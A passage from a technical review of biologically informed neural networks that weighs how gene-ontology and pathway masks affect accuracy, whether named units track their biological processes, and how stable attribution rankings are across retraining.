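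This is good evidence that real interactions contain information that random ones lack, and it doesn't depend on comparing two accuracy scores. But it doesn't contradict Caranzano and colleagues, because a network with both kinds of link can rely more on the real ones even if it could predict equally well with only random links. LEMBAS also uses direct interactions between molecules, which are much more specific than the membership lists in most pathway masks.

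## Where accuracy is lost and how looser designs recover it

When a biologically informed network predicts worse than a dense one, the cause may be the database, the way the designers fitted it into layers, or the training. Identifying the cause matters because better annotations won't help a network that never trained properly.

Most obviously, a hard mask loses every gene without an annotation. Gaps in the database can also affect the genes that remain. As Thapa and colleagues point out, an undiscovered mechanism has no gene set, so the network may be unable to combine signals from the genes involved unless they share another set.

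Fitting GO into layers also drops the links that skip levels. In Deep GONet, for example, the measurements connect only to terms at level 7, so a gene annotated only to more general terms has no GO connection.

Giving each term a single unit also discards information. In the toy network from the first section, "sugar breakdown" came to 1.5 when genes 1 and 2 had readings of 2 and 1, but it would also be 1.5 with readings of 0 and 2. The two samples might be quite different biologically, and the layers above can't recover the difference from that unit.

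Finally, deep sparse networks are hard to train because one unlucky starting weight can cut off a whole branch. Suppose "fat breakdown", with its output of 1.0 and weight of −0.4, were the only child of "energy production". The parent's total would be −0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3, which ReLU turns into 0. For that sample, the branch would pass nothing to the output and receive no training signal. In a dense layer, hundreds of other connections would make up for the bad one.

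### The connections in Deep GONet

Deep GONet shows how thin a layered version of GO can be. These figures follow from the connection counts that Bourgeais and colleagues published:

| Hidden layer | Incoming GO connections | Average per unit | Average per unit in the layer below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43,504 | 27.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1,709 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1,585 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1,010 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
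| 5 | 491 | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 175 | 1.9 | 0.7 |

(For the first hidden layer, the "layer below" is the 54,675 probes.)

Only the first layer combines many inputs, and even there the median term has 8 probes, while the largest has 1,357. The second layer has 1,386 units and 1,709 GO connections, or about 1.2 per unit. A unit with one connection can rescale its child's output, shift it and cut it off at zero, but can't combine it with other inputs. Without non-GO connections, any term in this layer that has no child at level 7 would output a constant.

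At least 80 of the 255 units in the fifth layer also have nowhere to send their output, because the layer has only 175 GO connections to the sixth. This is odd because placing terms by their longest path to the root should give each one a parent in the layer directly above. Perhaps the team used some types of GO link to place the terms but not to connect them. Whatever the reason, a strict version of this network would lack much of what GO contains.

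### Whether the non-GO connections are necessary

Deep GONet labelled every sample as cancer under the strongest penalty, from which Bourgeais and colleagues infer that accurate predictions need some non-GO connections. But predicting the same class for every sample can also mean that a network failed to train, and several of their own results suggest that this happened.

They also trained the same architecture with an ordinary L2 penalty, which discourages large weights whether or not GO contains the link. At high values of α, accuracy fell to the same 66%. This isn't decisive, because a strong L2 penalty also shrinks the GO weights and would eventually stop any network from learning. The results at α = 0.1 are better evidence, because with either penalty some of the ten networks reached about 90% and others stayed at 66%, although only their starting weights differed. If the GO connections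 couldn't carry the necessary information, all ten should have done badly.

The starting weights may explain the failures. Bourgeais and colleagues used He initialisation, which draws each weight at random with a variance of 2/n, where n is the unit's number of inputs. This keeps the signal about equally strong from layer to layer if all n connections carry it. In the second hidden layer, n is 1,574, but a unit has only about 1.2 GO connections, which alone would pass on roughly √(1.2/1,574), or 3%, of the signal's strength. Over all six hidden layers, the GO connections alone would pass on less than a hundred-millionth of it.

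A strong penalty may therefore remove the non-GO connections before the GO weights grow enough to replace them. The GO weights don't seem to have grown much, since their average size stayed between 0.01 and 0.1 at every value of α.

Other networks work without such connections. P-NET, which uses hard masks throughout, learned to recognise resistant prostate cancer. *GraphGONet* is a closer comparison to Deep GONet, because the same team built it for the same microarray data. It has only GO links, yet it matched Deep GONet's best accuracy.

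So non-GO connections aren't necessary for this task, though they may be necessary for Deep GONet's layers and training method. The trained network used them, mostly to bring in unannotated probes. A direct test would train the network with a hard mask from the start, with initial weights scaled to the remaining connections. If that network were still much less accurate, the missing connections would be the more likely cause.

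### Links that skip levels

GraphGONet restores the links that layered networks leave out and keeps the unit names just as readable. But it averages a term's children, so it can't learn to weight one child more than another. We can't tell from its accuracy how much the restored links contributed, because GraphGONet also changed the activation function, connected genes directly to general terms and let every term reach the output.

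Designers who prefer ordinary layers can copy a term forward instead. If "fat breakdown" had a parent two layers up, they would put a second "fat breakdown" unit in the layer between, whose only input is the original. They can extend branches that end early in the same way. The copies add no information, but they maintain a path through the network. However, several units then have the same name, so a layer-by-layer list of important terms may include one term more than once. Because each copy has only one input, it can also get stuck at zero, like the unit in the toy example.

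*TRAPS* compares BINN, a network built from copied pathways, with two looser designs on 2,622 patients with five types of cancer. GraphPath adds sideways links between pathways, and PATH weights those links by how many genes the pathways share. All three predict whether a patient received targeted drugs, whether they received radiation, and whether they survived for at least six months.

The extra links didn't improve accuracy. Most differences between the three models were within the margin of error. The clearest was in breast cancer survival, where BINN, the strict hierarchy, had an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.56 for GraphPath and 0.53 for PATH. BINN also led on prostate cancer survival, but that is weak evidence because at most 16 of the 496 patients died within six months, and a test set with a tenth of the patients would include only one or two of those deaths.

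TRAPS doesn't isolate the effect of the links, because each network kept its original training settings. All three networks also share a severe bottleneck, because they receive only one score for each of 1,706 pathways, some with as many as 1,000 genes, rather than the readings of individual genes. A fixed formula calculates the scores, so training can't adjust how much each gene counts. Predictions of whether patients with breast or lung cancer received radiation were close to chance, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58. The bottleneck may have contributed, although the paper suggests that the decision to give radiation depends more on clinical factors than on gene expression.

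### More outputs and more neurons per term

The intermediate outputs in P-NET and DCell make deep hierarchies easier to train. In P-NET, they also help with the bottleneck, because the final prediction averages all of them. A signal in a specific pathway can therefore affect the prediction without first passing through a series of more general ones. (TRAPS also has several outputs, but they serve a different purpose. There is one for each clinical outcome, and all of them share the layers below.)

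None of the P-NET comparisons described earlier removed the extra outputs, so they don't show how much accuracy these outputs add. Pedersen and colleagues found that P-NET performed about as well with two hidden layers as with six, which suggests that a shallower network could often avoid the problem. As with DCell, the extra outputs also make the units harder to interpret, because their errors train every unit to predict the phenotype, whatever its name.

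DCell and BioVNN widen the bottleneck by using several neurons per term. Thapa and colleagues describe a similar idea in PathCNN, which summarises each gene set with three principal components per type of measurement instead of a single number. Principal components are the combinations of the genes' readings that preserve as much of their variation as possible.

Using more neurons per term requires far more weights. If two terms have 20 neurons each, the link between them has 20 × 20 = 400 weights instead of one. Larger groups of neurons are also harder to interpret. A biologist can compare two patients' values for a single "DNA repair" unit, but 20 values have no obvious order or direction, so someone has to summarise them first.

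### Units without names

Another option is to keep the named units strict and add a few unnamed ones for whatever the database lacks. Seninge, Anastopoulos and colleagues (2021) did this for gene expression in individual cells in *VEGA is an interpretable generative model for inferring biological network activity*. VEGA is a variational autoencoder, which compresses each cell into a range of plausible values for each unit instead of a single value. Its encoder is dense, but its decoder is a single hard-masked layer in which each pathway unit can help reconstruct only the genes in its pathway.

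Seninge and colleagues masked the encoder, the decoder or both, and all three versions performed slightly worse than a fully dense one. They chose the masked decoder because it separated known cell types and states best. This fits Lieftinck's results on tumours, where a GO-based encoder made the cancer types harder to separate.

VEGA's unnamed units connect to every gene, including those without annotations. Seninge and colleagues report that these units improve training considerably, but that too many of them capture information that the named units should represent. They recommend at most 16. In one of their models, with 674 Reactome pathways and 6,998 genes, even 16 unnamed units have about 112,000 weights. An explanation that lists only pathways may therefore leave out a good part of what the model learned.

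Seninge and colleagues say that, even with these units, the single-layer decoder sacrifices predictive performance for interpretability. They also point out that its fixed connections prevent the model from correcting the database. An unnamed unit can reconstruct a gene that is missing from a pathway, but it can't add it to that pathway.

Lotfollahi, Rybakov and colleagues tried to solve this problem with expiMap, a similar autoencoder described in *Biologically informed deep learning to query gene programs in single-cell atlases* (2023). Its decoder can use a soft penalty on the weights of genes outside a unit's set. This penalty is proportional to the size of each weight, whereas Deep GONet's is proportional to its square. A squared penalty puts less pressure on a weight as it approaches zero, so Deep GONet ends up with millions of tiny non-GO weights. expiMap's penalty keeps the pressure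 constant, so many weights reach exactly zero. The few that remain nonzero form a short list of suggested additions to the pathway, which a biologist can check.

In one test, the team trained expiMap on healthy immune cells without B cells. They then added data that included B cells, along with a new unit for a B-cell pathway. After training, the unit had 84 active genes, 66 of them from the pathway. Of the 18 genes added from outside the pathway, nine were more highly expressed in B cells than in other cells in the same data, so at least half of the additions made sense.

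expiMap can also learn unnamed units when it receives new data. To stop them from duplicating the named ones, a further penalty discourages any statistical dependence between the two. Someone still has to work out what the new units represent. Lotfollahi and colleagues did this by comparing each unit's 50 most influential genes with known pathways.

expiMap seems to lose little by having named units. Across five tissues, it was competitive with scVI, an autoencoder without biological constraints, at combining data from different laboratories. It did better than scVI at matching untreated cells from a new study to healthy reference cells, with an average score of 0.68 against 0.47. When the team removed the five pathways that best distinguished treated from untreated cells, expiMap started to mix the two groups. The named pathways had evidently helped.

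However, these results may not be due to the soft penalty. Kunes, Walle and colleagues (2024), who propose a rival method in *Supervised discovery of interpretable gene programs from single-cell data*, say that expiMap's default settings don't let it add genes to a pathway, and that most demonstrations in the expiMap paper use those defaults. If so, much of the evidence for expiMap's accuracy comes from models with strict pathway membership.

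PINNet, the Alzheimer's network that Caranzano and colleagues tested, has a whole dense branch beside its pathway layer, rather than a few extra units. The mask therefore can't cut off any information, but the network may rely little on its named units, which may be why replacing the pathway links with random ones didn't make it less accurate. A ranking of pathways in such a network covers only the part of the prediction that passes through the pathway layer.

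### Small weights outside the gene set

de la Fuente, Lehmann and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space*, loosen the mask itself. Their encoder, SENA, uses the same formula as a hard mask, but the entries of M for genes outside the set are a small number λ instead of 0. With λ = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 on an outside gene counts as 0.08.

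The gene can still become important if training makes its weight large enough, but this takes longer. Multiplying by λ makes the weight's gradient λ times as large, and a change in the weight has only λ times the usual effect. Under plain gradient descent, the connection therefore adapts at λ² times the usual rate, or one hundredth of it when λ = 0.1.

The team measured how well an autoencoder with this encoder reconstructed gene expression in single cells, using 5,000 genes and GO terms with fewer than 30 genes each. They tested the SENA layer alone and with a dense layer after it. The errors below are in hundredths, and lower is better:

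| Encoder | SENA layer alone | With a dense layer after it |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (hard mask) | 2.28 | 2.25 |
| λ = 0.001 | 1.94 | 1.55 |
| λ = 0.01 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| λ = 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Fully dense | 1.04 | 1.35 |

In the one-layer version, the hard mask had more than twice the error of the dense encoder. Setting λ to 0.01 removed almost all the difference. At λ = 0.1, SENA had a lower error than the dense encoder in both versions. The gap was large in the two-layer version, but the dense encoder may have trained badly there, since its error was higher with two layers than with one.

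A λ of 0.1 leaves the units' names with little meaning. Each unit has at most 29 genes inside its set and at least 4,971 outside it. If the weights start at similar sizes with random signs, and the genes vary independently, each group's typical contribution grows with the square root of its size. That gives about √29 = 5.4 for the inside genes and 0.1 × √4,971 = 7.1 for the outside ones, so the unit would start out responding more to other genes than to its own. At λ = 0.01, the outside contribution would be 0.7, about an eighth of the inside one.

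de la Fuente and colleagues checked whether altering a gene changed the units whose sets contain it, and report that the units remained biologically meaningful at 0.001 and 0.01. Of the values they tried, 0.01 looks like the best compromise for this task.

Their main experiment, however, tested only λ = 0 (the hard mask) and λ = 0.1. They put SENA into a larger model that predicts gene expression after an experiment alters two genes at once. They trained this model on unaltered cells and cells with one altered gene, then scored it by the distance between the predicted and real distributions of cells. With λ = 0.1, the distance was about the same as with a dense encoder (1.58 versus 1.60 in the largest version). With the hard mask, it was 8–15% greater than with the dense encoder, depending on the size of the model. The hard mask thus reduced accuracy much less here than in reconstruction.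 On a second dataset, where the alterations had weaker effects, the model matched the dense version only at higher values of λ.

### Pruning the ontology

Pruning makes a network stricter, but it can also improve accuracy, as it did in ParsVNN, the pruned version of DrugCell. Pruning addresses overfitting, which a large ontology can cause even though its mask is sparse.

expiMap's method of switching off whole pathways shows how a network can do this during training. It adds a charge for each pathway k:

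pruning penalty = γ × Σ ‖w_k‖

Here w_k is the list of pathway k's decoder weights, ‖w_k‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty applies to the list as a whole, training tends either to keep a pathway or to set all its weights to zero. Training keeps a pathway only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty.

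Designers can also prune by hand before training. De la Fuente and colleagues kept 454 GO terms after discarding those that shared more than half their genes with another selected term, had fewer than five genes in the data, or were ancestors of other terms on the list.

A pruned network is easier to read because it has fewer units, but which units remain can be misleading. If two pathways carry the same information, the penalty may remove either one, so a missing pathway isn't necessarily irrelevant to the disease. Pruning also can't add a gene or link that the database lacks. It will help most when the ontology is too large for the number of samples, whereas unnamed units or a small λ will help most when the ontology omits something important.

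## Whether a named unit represents its term

Soft penalties, unnamed units and small weights outside the gene set all recover accuracy by letting information bypass the database, which makes the names less reliable. How much this matters depends on what a name is supposed to mean. If a unit is called "DNA repair", a reader could take that to mean any of the following:

- The unit receives the readings of the genes annotated to DNA repair.
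- The unit responds more strongly to those genes than to any other gene set.
- The unit's activation rises and falls with the amount of DNA repair in the cell.

A unit named "DNA repair" may not track that process, though a biologist who sees the name at the top of a list of important terms will probably assume it does. The wiring guarantees at most that the unit receives the right genes. Even with a hard mask, training can shrink most of their weights to almost zero. Thapa and colleagues warn that a unit may end up using only a small part of its gene set and may not keep the set's biological meaning. They add that researchers often don't discuss this possibility, and recommend treating interpretations of such units as suggestions.

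### The target-mask test

Bourgeais and colleagues tested whether the units in Deep GONet respond most to their own genes. They used the network with α = 0.01 and report results for its first hidden layer, where each of the 1,574 units has a different set of annotated probes. The test works as follows:

1. For each term, create a target mask that keeps the readings of the term's own probes and sets all others to zero. (The team had standardised the data to a mean of zero, so zero stands for an average reading.)
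2. Apply all 1,574 masks to every test sample, and calculate each unit's average activation under each mask.
3. For each unit, rank the masks by the activation they produced. The unit passes if its own mask comes first.

The toy network from the first section can illustrate this, in the soft-penalty version that keeps all eight gene weights. For the sample with readings of 2, 1, 2 and 3, the activations are:

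| Unit | Sugar genes only (1 and 2) | Fat genes only (2 and 3) | All four genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar breakdown | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fat breakdown | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.1 |

Both units respond more to their own genes than to the other set, so both pass. In Deep GONet, just over half did:

| Result for the unit's own gene set | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 850 | 54% |
| Ranked second to sixteenth | 121 | 8% |
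| No response, but a response to another set | 12 | 1% |
| No response to any set | 591 | 38% |

If the units' responses were unrelated to their names, only about one unit in the layer would rank its own set first, but 850 did. The 121 near misses may occur because related terms share many probes.

Most of the 603 units that did not respond to their own genes hardly affect the predictions, so they are a less serious problem than they seem. When Bourgeais and colleagues ranked the units by importance score, all 983 units that responded to at least one set were in roughly the top 1,000, while the 591 that responded to none generally ranked lower. The team concludes that the important units mostly match their terms, and that readers can ignore the units that responded to no set.

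### A unit taken over by unannotated probes

A few units are important but don't respond to their own genes. The most striking is the unit for GO:0071644, *negative regulation of chemokine (C-C motif) ligand 4 production*, which concerns a protein that attracts immune cells. The unit ranked 15th in importance, but its own probes didn't activate it at all.

The term has only two probes, whose connections to its unit have weights of 0.1 and 0.04. Of the 1,000 strongest non-GO connections into the first layer, 890 lead to this unit, and such connections come mainly from probes with no GO annotation. If each of the 890 has a weight of about 0.01, as the paper seems to indicate, their weights total about 8.9, more than 60 times the total for the two GO connections.

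The soft penalty does little to prevent this, because it squares the weights and so barely penalizes small ones. At α = 0.01, all 890 together would add only about 0.0009 to the training loss.

Bourgeais and colleagues suggest that training diverted such units to carry information from unannotated probes, and that the units now represent something unknown that helps prediction. They add that probes feeding the same diverted unit might have related functions, which could suggest new annotations. They plan to add separate neurons for unannotated genes in future versions.

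Without the target-mask test, the label could easily have misled a biologist who saw it near the top of a list. Immune signalling plays a part in many cancers, so the biologist could probably have found papers to support it.

### What the target-mask test cannot show

Passing the test mostly confirms that the penalty worked. The penalty shrinks a unit's weights for all probes except those assigned to its term, so the assigned probes should usually produce the largest response. If the team had assigned each term a random set of probes and trained with the same penalty, most of the active units would presumably have passed too. The test therefore can't show that a unit is related to the biological process it is named after.

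The masks also leave out all unannotated probes, which make up a third of the input. In the toy network, gene 4 belongs to neither gene set, so it plays no part in the test, and both units pass. But when all four genes are present, gene 4 silences the sugar breakdown unit and supplies more than half of the fat breakdown unit's activation. A unit in Deep GONet could likewise pass and still depend mainly on unannotated probes when it processes a real sample.

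The published results cover only the first layer of one trained network, although the team's explanations list important terms from all six layers. Units in the second layer have an average of about 1.2 GO connections. If a second-layer unit's only GO connection comes from one of the 603 units that don't respond to their own genes, the second-layer unit can't respond to those genes through GO connections either.

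### How much weight lies outside the Gene Ontology

The ratio of about 1,000 between the average GO and non-GO weights makes it sound as though GO connections must dominate. Bourgeais and colleagues calculate the two averages as

average GO weight = (1/L) × (1/n_GO) × Σ |W ⊙ C|

average non-GO weight = (1/L) × (1/n_non) × Σ |W ⊙ (1 − C)|

where L is the number of layers, n_GO and n_non are the numbers of connections of each kind, and C marks the GO connections as before. Both formulas divide by the number of connections, so the ratio between them compares typical connections and not totals. The factor 1/L cancels, and there are roughly 1,900 non-GO connections for each GO connection, so

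total non-GO weight ÷ total GO weight ≈ 1,900 ÷ 1,000 = 1.9

On these figures, the non-GO connections hold about 65% of the network's absolute weight. This share is uncertain because the paper gives the ratio of the averages only as an order of magnitude. If the ratio were 3,000 instead of 1,000, the share would be about 38%.

Positive and negative weights can cancel out, so a group of connections can hold a large share of the weight without having a large share of the influence. An average first-layer unit has about 28 GO connections and 54,600 non-GO ones. Under the assumptions used in the SENA calculation (weights of similar size within each group, random signs and independent inputs), the GO connections would contribute over 20 times as much as the non-GO ones.

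The strong non-GO connections are very unevenly spread, as GO:0071644 shows. Most active units probably respond mainly to their own genes, while a few respond mainly to others, and an average for the whole network can't show which are which. The ratio of average weights therefore doesn't establish Bourgeais and colleagues' claim that most of the information flows through the GO connections, though the claim may be true. Comparing the two kinds of input for each unit would be more informative.

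### Overlapping gene sets

A hard mask would have kept the unannotated probes out of GO:0071644, but an annotated gene's signal can still pass through the wrong unit. Most genes belong to several sets, and Thapa and colleagues point out that training can send a gene's signal through any of them, relevant or not. In the toy network, gene 2 belongs to both sugar breakdown and fat breakdown. If a disease affected gene 2 through fat breakdown, the network could still detect the disease through the sugar unit.

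The problem is clearest when the database has no term for the mechanism behind a disease. The genes involved still help predict the disease, so their signal reaches the output through other terms they belong to. Every term listed as important would then point to the wrong mechanism, even if the predictions were excellent.

Overlap between gene sets also causes problems in the autoencoder VEGA, whose training method discourages correlation between units. Seninge and colleagues note that the model may therefore select arbitrarily among equally informative, overlapping gene sets and miss an important one. To counter this, they use dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the model learns to keep some redundancy.

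In *Biologically informed variational autoencoders allow predictive modeling of genetic and drug-induced perturbations*, Doncevic and Herrmann (2023) also use dropout, and they give each term three neurons and average their activations. The decoder of their autoencoder, OntoVAE, follows the GO hierarchy from general terms down to genes. With one neuron per term, two terms with the same parents would receive the same input, and the extra neurons make them less alike. Neither dropout nor the extra neurons can show which of several overlapping terms is the biologically relevant one.

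Units can be hard to tell apart even when their gene sets differ. Lotfollahi and colleagues applied expiMap to pancreas cells from healthy and diabetic mice. The units for the cell's response to unfolded proteins and for attaching sugars to proteins had an absolute correlation of 0.93, although the top pathways in that analysis shared few genes. The correlation may well be real, since both processes are part of how cells make and process proteins. But when two units are so closely correlated, a high score for one adds little to the evidence from the other.

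### The sign of a unit

A high activation doesn't always mean that a process is more active. In the earlier *GraphGONet* example, sugar breakdown had an activation of 0.91 and an output weight of 1.5, so it contributed +1.36 to the output. Reversing the sign of every gene weight, every term's bias and every output weight changes the activation to −0.91, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), and the output weight to −1.5. Sugar breakdown still contributes +1.36.

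The two networks make the same prediction for every patient, but sugar breakdown looks high in one and low in the other. Training doesn't favor either version, so the random starting weights can determine which one emerges. ReLU units don't have this exact symmetry, but they can still learn negative weights and become active when their genes are expressed less than usual.

Seninge and colleagues allow only non-negative weights in VEGA's decoder, and Doncevic and Herrmann do the same in OntoVAE. A higher activation then always means higher predicted expression of the unit's genes. But some genes in a pathway work against it. A p53 pathway may include *MDM4*, for example, whose protein blocks p53. The predicted expression of *MDM4* must either increase with the unit's activation, like that of the other genes, or not depend on it at all.

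### Several signals in one unit

A unit may also represent both its term and something else. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of transformers (the type of network behind language models), calls a neuron polysemantic if it seems to represent several unrelated concepts. This is related to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) explains that if there are more features than neurons, the features can't each have their own neuron, so some neurons must respond to several.

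A named unit in a hard-masked network may have to summarise hundreds of genes in a single number. If some of those genes reflect inflammation and others reflect cell growth, and both help to predict the disease, training may combine the two signals in one unit. The mask lets a gene affect the output only through the terms it is annotated to. A patient with severe inflammation and one with rapid cell growth could then have the same activation in that unit.

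The target-mask test wouldn't detect this, because it only identifies the gene set that produces the largest response. We also can't infer from the 850 units that passed that the rest of the layer is equally clean. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that polysemantic neurons and neurons with a single clear meaning often occur in the same layer, in both small artificial models and real networks.

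These three works are about other kinds of network, so it is uncertain how common superposition is in biologically informed ones. A model that only has to separate cancer from normal tissue may need few features, and so have less need to combine them than a language model.

### Whether activations follow the process

The best way to test whether a unit tracks its process is to use cells in which the process is known to be active. Bourgeais and colleagues left the link between a unit's activation and its biological function to future work. Doncevic and Herrmann "postulate" that the two correspond in OntoVAE.

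VEGA has passed some tests of this kind. When Seninge and colleagues used data from immune cells treated with interferon-β, a protein that triggers antiviral defences, the unit for interferon signalling separated treated from untreated cells. In a more demanding test on laboratory-grown brain tissue, they compared the unit for cell division with the expression of *MKI67*, a standard marker of dividing cells that isn't in the unit's gene set. The R² was 0.64, a fairly close match.

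This is better evidence than the target-mask test, because the mask gives the unit no direct link to *MKI67*. But VEGA's dense encoder calculates each unit's activation from all the genes in the data, which may well have included *MKI67*.

expiMap's units for interferon signalling also responded to interferon-β in every cell type. However, interferon-β has a strong effect on many genes, so it is a fairly easy case. In *Supervised discovery of interpretable gene programs from single-cell data*, Kunes and colleagues analysed existing data on immune cells from three donors, which another team had exposed to three different stimuli: interferon-γ, a bacterial molecule called LPS, and PMA, a chemical that mimics the activation of T cells. Only Spectra, their own method, found a matching gene program for all three in the right condition and the right type of cell. expiMap and Slalom, an older statistical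 model that also starts from known gene sets, did not.

In data from breast tumours, expiMap and Slalom also attributed some programs specific to T cells, such as exhaustion, to other types of immune cell. Kunes and colleagues think this happened because many of the genes take part in several programs. If so, overlapping gene sets cause errors in real data as well as in theory. Spectra had the advantage of receiving each cell's type as an input, so it could confine T-cell programs to T cells.

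These tests all involve models trained to reconstruct or explain gene expression, which gives some reason to expect a unit's activity to follow the expression of its genes. A classifier like Deep GONet is trained only to predict the phenotype, so there is less reason to expect its units to track the processes they are named after.

### Naming features after training

The alternative is to train a network without names, find out what it has learned, and only then look for names. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, did this with Geneformer and scGPT, two transformers that had each learned from at least 30 million cells. The method for Geneformer had four steps:

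1. Run 2,000 cells through the model and record the 1,152 numbers that represent each gene in each cell, at all 18 layers.
2. For each layer, train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct those numbers from 4,608 features, of which only 32 can be active at a time. This encourages each feature to represent one recognisable pattern.
3. For each feature, list the 20 genes that activate it most strongly.
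4. Check whether that list overlaps with entries in GO, KEGG, Reactome or two other databases more than chance would explain. Any matching entries serve as names.

Of the 82,525 features produced for Geneformer, 52% matched at least one database entry. For scGPT, 31% of 24,527 features did. A feature with no match stays unnamed, whereas every unit in Deep GONet has a name, even if it is inactive or represents something other than its term. The features' names are still ambiguous, because Geneformer's named features have nearly eight matches each on average and someone has to decide which one describes the feature best.

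Kendiukhov describes the superposition in Geneformer as "massive", with 82,525 features in 1,152 dimensions, a ratio of more than 70. That ratio is misleading because it counts the features of 18 layers but the dimensions of only one. Each layer has about four features per dimension, a ratio set by the size Kendiukhov chose for the autoencoder. The results are compatible with superposition but don't measure its extent.

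There is some evidence that the names describe what the features do. Kendiukhov switched off 50 features with many database matches, one at a time, and measured how Geneformer's predictions changed. In the median case, the effect on genes in the feature's named process was 2.36 times as large as the effect on other genes. For scGPT the ratio was 0.98, which means no difference, but the scGPT test was weaker because the original expression values were no longer available and every gene had to be given the same value.

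The features did much worse on a test of gene regulation. Kendiukhov used data from cells in which an earlier experiment had reduced the activity of 48 transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. If Geneformer had learned which genes each factor controls, the features that changed should have been related to those genes. They were for only 3 of the 48 factors, and for 5 when Kendiukhov trained the autoencoder on cells from more tissues. The database of known targets is incomplete, so the true number may be higher. Still, most of the named features seem to reflect which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others.

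## Whether rankings of important terms can be trusted

Even if every unit in Deep GONet represented its term perfectly, a doctor would still need to know which of the 4,771 units mattered for a particular patient's diagnosis. Finding them requires a post-hoc attribution method, which calculates importance scores, even though the designers call the network self-explainable.

### How attribution methods score a unit

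Deep GONet's scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the output and works backwards. Each unit passes its score down to the units that feed it, in proportion to how much each added to its total:

R_i = Σ_j [a_i × w_ij ÷ (z_j + ε)] × R_j

Here R_i is the score of unit i, a_i is its activation, and w_ij is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer. The value z_j is unit j's total before the non-linear function, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The output unit's score is its total before the sigmoid.

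In the toy network from the first section, that total was 0.2. The only unit feeding the output was energy production, with an activation of 0.6 and a weight of 2, so its score is (0.6 × 2 ÷ 0.2) × 0.2 = 1.2. Its own total was 0.6, and its two children share its score as follows:

- sugar breakdown = (1.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.6) × 1.2 = 1.8
- fat breakdown = (1.0 × −0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 1.2 = −0.8

The remaining 0.2 belongs to the bias. Sugar breakdown therefore ranks first, but its score of 1.8 overstates the effect of removing it. If we switch it off, energy production's total falls to −0.3, ReLU turns this into 0, and the output drops by 1.2, from 0.2 to −1.

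DeepLIFT, which P-NET's designers used, also works backwards through the layers. SHAP adds the units (or, more often, the inputs) one at a time in every possible order and averages the change in the output each one causes. In the toy network, sugar breakdown raises the output by 1.8 if it is added first and by 1.2 if it is added after fat breakdown, so its SHAP value is 1.5. Fat breakdown has a SHAP value of −0.5. Trying every order is impossible with thousands of units, so software approximates the average.

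The methods rank these two units in the same order, but their rankings can differ widely in larger networks. *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, a 2026 study of gene activity in blood, compared three lists of the 20 most important genes. One came from SHAP and another from permutation importance, which measures how much worse the predictions get when one gene's values are shuffled between samples. The third came from the attention weights that a graph network learns for its links. The SHAP and permutation lists shared two genes, and the attention list shared none with either.

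### Rankings that change when the network is retrained

Training starts from random weights, so two networks with the same wiring and data can reach the same accuracy in different ways. *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* (Fortelny and Bock, 2020) showed how this affects importance scores. Its networks are wired according to gene regulation instead of pathway membership. Gene expression feeds units for transcription factors, which feed units for signalling proteins, which lead to cell-surface receptors. One network predicted whether T cells had received a signal through their main receptor with a median AUC of 0.984, about as good as dense networks.

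Fortelny and Bock first simulated a small network in which two hidden units carried the same useful information. When they trained it repeatedly, the two units' scores had a correlation of −0.79 across the runs. The network needed only one of the units, and which one it used varied by chance. A biologist who trained it only once would have concluded that one protein mattered much more than the other.

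They solved this with dropout, as VEGA does, which makes the network less likely to rely on only one of the units. The correlation rose to 0.99. In the T cell network, switching off 10% of the units raised the median correlation between runs from 0.737 to 0.912 and hardly changed the AUC. They also found that units with several informative genes didn't reliably score higher than units with only one, and corrected this by dropping random inputs too.

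Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, tested whether P-NET has the same problem. They reproduced the published network and trained it 50 more times, changing only the random seed. All the networks predicted about equally well, so there was no reason to prefer the published one's ranking. Many units had similar importance scores in every run, but a substantial number had a published score well outside the usual range. In each of the last two hidden layers, the published network's most important unit ranked second in the retrained ones.

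Dropping from first to second is not a large change, and P-NET's best-known results don't depend on the exact order. But all these networks were trained on data from the same patients, and the rankings would probably change more with a new group of patients.

DTox, which predicts whether chemical compounds are toxic from the proteins they are likely to bind, was much less stable. Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained 51 versions of it and found correlations between their importance scores ranging from 0.98, where two networks ranked the units almost identically, to −0.98, where one ranking was nearly the reverse of the other. Noise alone would tend to produce correlations near zero, so some of the runs must differ systematically. They recommend averaging the scores of many retrained networks, which makes sense for P-NET, but DTox's opposing rankings would mostly cancel out.

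Networks without named units have this problem too. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* trained ten networks on DNA variants and measured how much each variant's score varied between them. With DeepLIFT, the standard deviation was typically about 45% of the average score. *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods* compared the 100 genes ranked most important for cancer survival by networks trained on different subsets of patients, using an index that is 1 for identical lists and about 0 for lists that overlap only by chance. The median index was about 0.02 for permutation importance. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP, did much better, but its median in one type of brain tumour was only a little above 0.41, so well over half of the list changed.

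Rankings can be accurate under favourable conditions. In the simulated plants of Kontolati and colleagues, four substances controlled when a bud grew, and the network's wiring followed the true pathways. The team changed the value of each substance's unit and measured the effect on the prediction. Sucrose and cytokinins ranked highest, followed by auxin, with strigolactones far behind, which matched their true influence in the simulation. When the team retrained the network, a unit's correlation with its substance often changed sign but kept about the same strength. However, there were only four units to rank, and the wiring had none of the gaps or errors that a pathway database can introduce.

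Their maize results also show that an important unit does not always represent its gene. The unit for *zap1* had the second-largest effect on predicted flowering time, but its value correlated only weakly with the measured expression of *zap1*.

### Hubs that score highly whatever the data

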